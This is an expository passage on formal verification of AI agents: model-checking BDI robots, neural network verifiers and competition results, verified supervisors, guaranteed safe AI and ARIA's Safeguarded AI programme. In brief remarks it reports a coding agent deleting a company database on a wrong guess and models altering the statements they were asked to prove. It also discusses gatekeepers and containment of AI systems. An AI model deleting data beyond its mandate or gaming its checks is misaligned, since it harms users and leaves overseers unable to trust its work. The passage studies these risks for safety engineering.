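Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty.

The program doesn't control what the sensors report, so the engineers first listed every perception that could affect its decisions. The only one was whether the robot sees a person. They then replaced the sensors with a random choice between yes and no. AJPF follows both branches of each random choice. If the robot took the squares in a fixed order and got one report in each, there would be ten possible runs, one for each square where it could find a survivor and one for finding none. AJPF verified the property across all the branches of the real program.

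Suppose the programmer had instead let the robot leave once it had checked every other square. AJPF would return a run with eight reports of "no survivor", followed by the robot's arrival in the ninth square. At that point the robot believes it can leave, although it has found nobody and hasn't yet recorded the last square as empty. A tester who always placed the survivor in one of the first eight squares would never see this fault.

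The proof makes no assumption about the sensors, so it holds even if they are broken. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the robot will find anyone. To prove that, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

AJPF had already shown that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares. By the assumption about movement, it really has been in all of them, including the one with the person. By the assumption about the sensors, it must then have believed it saw the person, which is a contradiction. The robot therefore eventually finds the person. The argument fails if the person can move, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

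Allowing for every possible perception takes a lot of computation. Dennis and colleagues also checked a cruise-control agent that receives four yes-or-no perceptions, which gives 16 combinations, including one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. A faulty sensor could report that combination, so it isn't clear that the checker should leave it out. A version that changes lanes has seven perceptions and 128 combinations. AJPF is also slow. Checking two properties of a satellite formation took half an hour for 1,892 states and just over an hour for 3,333, or roughly one state per second.

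A failed attempt at a proof can still reveal a flaw in the agent. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues describe a satellite agent that had to return to its path after a broken fuel line pushed it away. They tried to prove that it would always get back but could not, partly because the satellite could try to go to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery.

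### A guarantee about choices

The general guarantee that Fisher and colleagues want from such an agent is

B(φ → F bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. This safety property concerns only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, whereas the traditional one, G ¬bad, concerns what happens in the world.

AJPF can't check the guarantee in this general form, because its B operator accepts only simple facts and not statements about what leads to what. Engineers check particular cases instead, after someone has condensed the consequences into a named belief. For the cruise-control agent, the property was

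G(A accelerate → B safe)

One proof shows that the car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. A formula determines the safe distance from both cars' positions, speeds and braking power. Another group, Loos and colleagues, had already proved that cars following the formula don't collide. The two proofs support each other as long as the car correctly computes whether its distance is safe.

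Fisher and colleagues settle for proofs about an agent's choices because nobody can model the world exactly, so the effects of an action are never certain. Dennis and colleagues add that a proof about outcomes depends on the world model's assumptions, which users may never notice.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that people judge each other this way. A pilot who makes the safest decision the instruments allow has behaved safely, even if the instruments were wrong. Safety cases for aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, but engineers can check this for a program. They can also distinguish a robot that causes harm by accident from one that identified the danger and went ahead. The distinction matters for repairs because only the first robot might be helped by a better sensor.

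An agent that chooses carefully but has false beliefs can do just as much damage as a careless one. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database said it had guessed that only the test environment was at risk. A BDI agent that believed this could have deleted the database without violating the guarantee. An agent with no beliefs about consequences satisfies the formula whatever it does, because it never believes that an action leads to harm.

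Designers can partly fix this by requiring the agent to hold a positive belief before it acts. The cruise-control property requires one, so a car with no information about the distance ahead may not accelerate, because it doesn't believe it is safe. The rule against taxiing without clearance works the same way. But someone has to decide in advance which actions need which beliefs, much as Weld and Etzioni's users had to list what the agent must not disturb.

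Fisher and colleagues prove whether an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and they accept that their proofs don't cover whether those beliefs are accurate. This limit was reasonable when the sensors measured distance or fuel pressure, but it leaves out much more when a neural network identifies what is in a camera image.

### What an end-to-end network takes away

The method relies on three features of the agent's design. An end-to-end neural network, which turns raw sensor data directly into actions, has none of them.

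The BDI agent makes its decisions in a separate component, so engineers can disconnect the sensors and feed it arbitrary perceptions instead. In an end-to-end driving network, the same layers process the image and determine the steering, so no message such as "car ahead" passes between components.

The agent's beliefs also have names, such as "safe", unlike a network's internal numbers. Engineers can still compare the network's actions with facts about the road, but they can't tell whether those numbers represented the gap as too small when the network accelerated.

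Finally, the agent has few enough perceptions and choices for a checker to go through them all. By contrast, a colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels, the size used in one current test of network verifiers, consists of 8,112 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^19,536 possible images.

### Solving for a bad output

Engineers can't test a network on all those images, but a network is a mathematical function, so they can reason about a whole region of inputs at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that this could work for small networks, using a method called Reluplex.

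Reluplex verifies a neural network by searching for a counterexample. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and the program tries to solve for an input in that region that produces that output. Much of a network consists of weighted sums, which are linear equations that the simplex method usually solves quickly. The units between them, called ReLUs, make the problem hard. Each ReLU turns a sum x into max(0, x), which creates two cases: either x is positive and passes through unchanged, or the output is zero. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90.

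Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It first solves the linear part of the problem while ignoring the ReLU conditions, then repairs the units whose values violate them. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit keeps needing repairs. A solution that satisfies every condition is a counterexample to the property, and if no case has a solution, the property is proved.

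Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The original tests took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 competition used 186 tests on these networks and allowed 116 seconds for each.

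Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This puts it in a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a network. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the puzzle requires "a or b or not c". The unit

max(0, c − a − b)

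outputs 1 when the requirement fails, which happens only if a and b are false and c is true. Otherwise it outputs 0. A network can have one such unit for each requirement and subtract their sum from 1. Its output then reaches 1 exactly when all the requirements hold. Further units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A program that could quickly find out whether any such network can output 1 would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly too. The competition includes 100 networks built in this way, because their correct answers are known in advance and can expose faulty verifiers.

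The result concerns the worst case, and many useful networks are easier. The best current tools use *bound propagation*, which calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2. That is too high to prove the requirement, because both terms can't be 1 at the same time. A better method bounds each term with a straight line instead of a single number. For x between −1 and 1, the first term is never above (x + 1)/2 and the second is never above (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

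When the lines are still too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and calculates new limits for each part. The limits can be wider than the true range but never narrower, so if they meet the requirement, the tool has proved it. If they don't, the tool has to look for an actual counterexample or split again.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. The main track had 3,373 tests, each with its own time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or about 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as each collision-avoidance network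 has.

Researchers proposed the competition's tests and the participating teams voted on which to include, so these figures don't show that engineers can verify 94% of networks in general use. The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding is another weak point, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results.

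### Stable output near a given input

The usual property in these tests is *local robustness*. It requires that if no pixel of an image x changes by more than a small amount ε, the network gives the changed image x′ the same label:

(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) → label(x′) = label(x)

Researchers care about local robustness because changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary network mistake one object for another. A proof of local robustness rules out such mistakes for every possible change of that size, which testing cannot do, but it proves much less than that an agent does no harm.

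Each proof applies only to a small region around one image. In one set of tests, ε ranges from one to eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. In another, a robot's camera moves slightly, in some cases by a hundredth of a millimetre. The next image the robot sees will almost certainly lie outside every region that anyone has checked.

The proof shows that the network answers consistently within its region, but the answers can still be wrong. A network that classifies a stop sign and every similar image as a speed limit sign counts as robust. Engineers avoid this by starting from images that people have labelled, so the proof depends on a human judgement for each one. The formula covers the label but not what the car does next or who is in the road, and whether a misread sign hurts anyone depends on both.

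Even this limited property is hard to obtain. A researcher trained some of the competition's networks with the latest methods for making proofs possible. One labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but the winning tool could prove for only 66.0% that the correct label would stay the same under changes of up to two brightness steps. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

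The tests closest to language models concern chatbots that should admit to being machines or handle medical questions safely. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier then must prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so the list for a new wording can fall outside the box.

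Some tests require more, such as the collision-avoidance properties, which cover whole ranges of speeds and distances. Another set, cersyve, covers simple control tasks. It combines the network with equations for how the controlled system moves, and requires a safety property to hold throughout a bounded range of states. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Such requirements are possible because every input is a quantity with a known meaning, unlike the pixels in a camera image.

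Verification therefore still has the structure it had for logic-based agents, in which a tool searches for a way a program can violate a formula. Tools can now search networks far beyond what they could handle in 2017. But engineers can mostly no longer write the formulas they care about, because learned networks lack the explicit symbols that logic-based agents had.

### Robots with a verified decision-maker

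Some robot designers restore those symbols by keeping neural networks out of the main decisions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose that a BDI agent choose a robot's plans while neural networks do narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes an inspection robot built from modules, each with a contract that states what it guarantees to the others. The decision-making module is a Gwendolen program, and AJPF checks that the program meets its contract.

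This arrangement brings back the boundary, the named beliefs and the short list of choices, but it also makes the agent's beliefs depend on a network. If the network fails to recognise a drum of nuclear waste, the agent may drive into it even if every decision it makes is correct.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) instead use a verified BDI agent as a supervisor that watches a separate driving system and can stop the robot. They built this for a four-wheeled robot meant to inspect nuclear waste stores. The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan, which sends a stop signal and records the belief "stopped" when the laser scanner reports something too close. Another component passes on the driving system's commands until it receives the stop signal, then replaces them with a speed of zero.

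AJPF proved this property of the agent:

G(B too_close → F B stopped)

The requirement used the word "immediately", but AJPF can't express exact times, so the formula uses "eventually". A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy it. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it has sent the stop signal, without checking the wheels. This resembles the shopping agent that writes "eaten" into its belief store, except that here the signal normally does stop the robot. Benjumea and colleagues separately proved that a simplified model of the component between the two systems passes on only a speed of zero after a stop signal.

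The evidence that the robot really stops comes from tests. In a laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the agent had to step in so often that they adjusted the driving system to stay further from obstacles. Their design allows the driving system to contain neural networks, but the one they tested used conventional probabilistic navigation software. The supervisor also shared its laser scanner and computer with the driving system, so a single fault could disable both. The researchers would separate the two in a final version.

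How widely this approach is used will depend on which parts of an agent designers build with learning. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) reports that combining the two is becoming more popular, but that it is still unclear how developers should use learning in their designs. If a network only supplies beliefs, the existing proofs about the agent's choices still apply. If it also selects plans, AJPF can treat the selection as another random choice and check every plan the network might pick, but it can no longer prove properties that depend on the network picking the right one.

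A supervisor like the one in Safe-ROS avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the driving system makes its decisions. However, it can enforce only rules expressed in terms of the few things it perceives, and it needs a response that is always safe. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping isn't always safe, since the robot might stop beside something hazardous.

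## Guarantees built on a world model, a specification and a verifier

The proofs described so far cover only an agent's choices or a network's outputs. Since 2023, a group of researchers has argued that powerful AI systems should also come with guarantees about their effects on the world, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It is the most ambitious attempt yet to revive the formal guarantees of logic-based agents.

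### Obstacles to verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first circulated in 2016) explained why such guarantees would be hard to get. A conventional verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. Learning makes all three inputs harder to supply.

Engineers who verify a device driver usually let the modelled environment do more than the real one can, so a driver that handles every modelled sequence of events also handles the real ones. In rush-hour traffic, however, engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter, and if they let the other cars do almost anything, the verifier reports many crashes that would never happen. The other two inputs raise the problems already described, since nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" and the network may keep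 changing as new data arrives. Seshia and colleagues add that most verification tools gave yes-or-no answers where these systems need quantities such as probabilities, and that engineers had no method for designing learned components to be correct from the start.

They proposed to get around the lack of a formula for the vision module by specifying the behavior of the whole car instead. For example, a requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object doesn't mention any learned component. They also wanted the car to rely on assumptions about its environment that are sufficient to guarantee this requirement and that it can check while driving.

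### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework from the same inputs. It is a position paper with 17 authors, including Seshia, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In this framework, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur.

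In the formal version, the world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution is enough when the odds are known, as with a fair die. When nobody knows the odds, the model can include several distributions, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The specification gives each policy π a score between 0 and 1:

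ψ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1]

The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

This is the theorem "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ", with the world model in place of φ. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the separation of world model, specification and verifier to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. The verifier's answer can now be a probability, and the AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that the system's outputs are safe.

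Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
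| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that relies on networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
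| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

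A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. In OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, one model grades others against a plain-language document. Both the specification and the verifier in that test would be at level 2.

### A learned controller for a water tank

Suppose a waterworks trains a neural network to run the pump that fills a storage tank. Let h be the water level in centimetres. Each minute the network chooses u, the amount the pump adds, between 0 and 10 cm. Customers draw an amount d, which the engineers know only to be between 2 and 6 cm. The world model is

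h′ = h + u − d, with 2 ≤ d ≤ 6

where h′ is the level a minute later. The taps run dry below 20 cm and the tank overflows above 180 cm, so the specification is G(20 ≤ h ≤ 180).

The verifier considers the worst case at each end. If customers draw 6 cm, the level must not fall below 20, and if they draw 2 cm, it must not rise above 180. The network therefore has to satisfy

26 − h ≤ u ≤ 182 − h

at every level from 20 to 180. If it does, a tank that starts within the limits is still within them after one minute, and so after two minutes, and so on forever. A guarantee about the tank's whole future thus reduces to a check on the network's inputs and outputs. At 20 cm the network must add at least 6 cm and at 180 cm at most 2, while between 26 and 172 cm any pump setting is safe. The network verifiers described in the previous section could check this, since the network has only one input.

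Suppose a pipe bursts and drains 15 cm a minute. The theorem is still true, but the tank empties. Widening the model to allow draws of up to 15 cm a minute wouldn't help, because the pump can't keep up with such a draw, so no controller could meet the specification.

For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that has a more modest specification and needs weaker assumptions. Here the monitor could calculate d from successive readings and hand over control when d leaves the expected range. The backup could shut both the inlet and the outlet, which keeps the level constant as long as the tank itself doesn't leak, but customers get no water. The handover may also come too late. If the level is 25 cm and the pump adds 7 cm, the burst brings it down to 17 cm before the next reading.

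The guarantee can also allow for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million per minute, the guarantee for a full year is only about 59%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about two in a billion, and engineers would have to justify that number with evidence about real pipes.

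### "The only path to controllable AGI"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already gone further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is probably the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In their plan, AI writes *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not run anything without such a proof.

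They expect most of this software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would discover an algorithm, and other tools would extract it as code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the learned algorithm into a Python program, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on extracting code from a network. They point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a model of the world may be easier to write than a readable version of the agent.

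The "only path" argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a system's safety can't be proved from its description, then the system is unsafe in some situation consistent with that description, and a hostile AGI may find that situation. But the situation may be impossible in reality. For example, the tank can't be proved safe if the model allows draws of 15 cm, even if no pipe ever bursts. A missing proof may therefore reflect a gap in the description rather than a flaw in the system.

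Both proposals assume that people can specify harm, that engineers can model the world conservatively, that someone can find the proofs, and that the verified system will be the one people use.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition of harm that gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and sets a default utility for the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default when some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose losing a database has utility 0.1, keeping it has utility 0.8 and the default is 0.7. An agent that deletes the database causes harm, because leaving it alone would have led to 0.8. An agent that keeps the database but passes up an improvement worth another 0.1 causes no harm, because 0.8 is above the default. If the default were 0.85, passing up the improvement would count as harm. Someone therefore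 has to choose the default, just as the designers of impact penalties had to choose a baseline. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is also one of the baselines used for impact penalties.

Even with a definition of harm, an engineer can't easily tell which outputs are harmful. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and whether a chatbot's advice hurts anyone depends on who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applying their definition in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge", and warn that simpler stand-ins for harm tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them.

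Dalrymple and colleagues mainly reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. Engineers can require that a machine never admits anyone without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser never makes certain known pathogens. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, forbidding some harmless actions to exclude all the harmful ones. They also exclude specifications with unlimited scores, so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and has no reason to go further. This brings back satisficing and its old weakness, that a system can completely satisfy a wrong condition.

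They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do. That is a fair answer to people who prefer another method, but a general-purpose assistant still lacks such a specification.

### Modelling the world conservatively

A proof applies to a model, and most of the risk may lie outside that model. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors in the computer but didn't cover the landing itself.

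Biology is the hardest test for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that would verify, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what this kind of proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, whereas a new virus can affect a whole human body for years. A synthesiser that rejects every sequence on a fixed list doesn't need to predict biological effects, but it accepts any dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

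Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty instead of predicting everything. It can represent a person as a set of possible behaviours, as the tank model does with customers, and the system must then be safe for all of them. This works when the set is small enough to leave the system some safe actions, but a chatbot's users can do almost anything with its answers.

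Another reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the system could cause harm by finding a single plan that works, and a guarantee has to rule out every such plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof based on today's physics could lose its relevance when the theory is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They accept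 that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that researchers must infer from data.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labor needed to find proofs seemed a decisive objection to such guarantees. Ammann notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or around 340 lines per person per year. *On Controllability of AI* includes the suspicion that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

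In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro described writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps, and predicted that AI would soon take them over. Even when a proof is very difficult to find, checking it is quick and mechanical. One checker for ordinary mathematics is about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker.

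Much of this prediction has come true. Tegmark and Omohundro's evidence in 2023 included a Meta system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of machine-checked mathematics that people had already proved. Ammann reports that in 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

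The results for software are also strong. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, spread over three proof languages. General-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in the language that suited them best, but their success rates in the other two were only 44% and 27%. In 2026 the team behind Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

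Neural controllers are harder to verify because their behaviour doesn't divide into steps that a proof can follow. Ammann's programme is therefore pursuing *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be and shrinks as the system runs. For the tank, it could be the distance between the water level and the target of 100 cm. If the network switches the pump off above 110 cm and runs it at full power below 90 cm, this distance shrinks by at least 2 cm a minute outside that band. The water can start at most 80 cm from the target, so it reaches the band within 35 minutes. For more complicated systems, researchers can train a second network as the certificate and check that its output always shrinks as required.

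### Why specifications haven't become as cheap

Suppose finding proofs takes 80% of the work in a verification project, and specification and modelling take the other 20%. If AI cuts the work of finding proofs to a hundredth, the total falls to 20.8% of the original, and specification and modelling make up 96% of what is left.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with those tasks too, by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. But no 300-line program can determine whether a specification captures what people want. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof when it runs, but a faulty specification can go unnoticed until it causes damage. Developers can also train models on millions of automatically checked proofs, but they have no comparable source of feedback about specifications.

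Mathematics avoids most of this difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what this means, and it needs no model of the physical world. Software is a harder case. The zlib theorem would also be true of a program that "compressed" every file by copying it unchanged. Anyone who wants smaller files has to add that requirement or test for it separately.

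Some software projects start with a usable specification. When AI translates an old program into a safer language, engineers can require the new version to behave like the old one. But this requirement also preserves any mistakes in the old program's logic. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says proof checkers are much harder for an AI system to game than software tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. This is true only if the system can't change the statement it has to prove. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, some models did change it. Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

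### Whether people will use the verified system

A proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the physical machine a customer receives matches that design. To confirm that a DNA synthesiser does, an inspector would have to rule out manufacturing defects and hidden circuits. Chatbot users can check even less, because the program runs on someone else's computer.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is secure hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, and a worldwide standard under which powerful chips run only proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues add that proofs could help rivals cooperate, since each side could check them without trusting the other. They compare this to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible. They also expect verification to take less work once developers can reuse specifications and tools. These answers depend on widespread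 adoption, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. In a 2026 plan, Ammann still considers it an open problem how an outsider could know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

The main practical test of guaranteed safe AI has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let other AI systems act only with verified safety guarantees, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

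In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof, then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can use an equally powerful model without one. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

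These changes count against the assumption that people will use the verified system, but they are weak evidence about whether such a system could work, because ARIA changed course before attempting a large demonstration. The projects on physical systems it had already funded are continuing. One team, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, and is now working with industrial partners.

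By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They build on a 2012–2017 US military programme that produced verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. The specification and the model are easier to write for software, because a programming language has exact rules and engineers can list what an attacker is allowed to do. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified software can make computers harder for an AI system to break into, but it doesn't show that the AI system will use its legitimate access well. ARIA's projects also include work on containing AI agents, where a verified program would limit what an agent can do without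 having to predict its choices.

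## Keeping a guarantee while the agent learns and acts

If an agent changes its plan after engineers have verified it, the proof may no longer hold. Rechecking the whole plan after every change would be reliable but slow, so in 2000 Gordon looked for changes that need no recheck and for faster ways to recheck the others.

### Two rovers and a lander

In Gordon's example, a far rover collects samples and hands them to a carrier rover, which takes them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine. It lists the agent's states, the actions allowed in each, and the next state, which may depend on what the other agents have just done. The far rover is either collecting or delivering, the carrier is either receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. The team has two requirements:

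- The carrier never delivers while the lander is transmitting: G ¬(carrier delivers ∧ lander transmits).
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives: G(far rover delivers → F lander receives).

Both concern more than one agent, so a model checker has to search the team's 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states instead of each plan separately. A team of n agents with k states each has kⁿ joint states, so the computation needed for a check grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon's larger tests had three agents with 45 states each, or 91,125 joint states, and a fourth such agent would bring that to about 4.1 million.

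A single adjustment usually affects only a small part of the joint table of next states. For the three 45-state agents, with 12 joint actions, the table has 1,093,500 entries, and changing one entry in one agent's plan changes only 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them. On a workstation of the time, updating those entries took about half a millisecond, while rebuilding the whole table took 193 milliseconds.

### Adjustments that need no recheck

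A plan allows a set of possible runs, and it meets a requirement if every run does. Deleting a transition between states, or narrowing the condition for taking it, can remove runs but can't add any, so every requirement that held before still holds. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nobody has to check the plan against those requirements again.

A deletion that cuts the path from a delivery to the lander's receipt doesn't break the second requirement. Runs in this theory never end, so a run that gets stuck after the delivery doesn't count. The result therefore relies on the learning program to leave the agent with a next move in every situation. A plan with no runs at all would satisfy every requirement, and Gordon notes that the learning program must also check that it hasn't produced such a useless plan.

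| Adjustment | "Never" requirements | "Whenever p, eventually q" requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Still hold | Still hold |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or stay in that state instead | Still hold for a single plan, but need a recheck in a team with separate plans | Need a recheck |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Need a recheck | Need a recheck |

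A change that preserves every "never" requirement about one agent can still violate a requirement on its team. In the original plans, if the far rover hands samples to the carrier while the lander transmits, the carrier moves on to delivering and the lander moves on to receiving. Suppose the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state instead. It gains no new action, so any "never" requirement about the lander alone still holds. But the carrier now starts delivering while the lander may still be transmitting, which the team's first requirement forbids.

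### Rechecking only what changed

Suppose a plan must never allow action e, and a step that allowed action a now also allows action c. Because the plan passed before the change, the checker only has to confirm that c is not e. On the combined plan of three 45-state agents, this took two millionths of a second, compared with 0.2 seconds for a full check.

The largest speed-up, about half a billion times, came from a similar shortcut for "whenever p, eventually q" requirements. A full check took 48 minutes on average, partly because it looked for every violation and found more than 12,000 per run. The shortcut took six millionths of a second because it examines only the conditions on the changed transition. It never approves a harmful change, but half of its verdicts on the 45-state plans were false alarms. A false alarm only makes the learning program try another adjustment, and it can try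 many in the time a full check takes.

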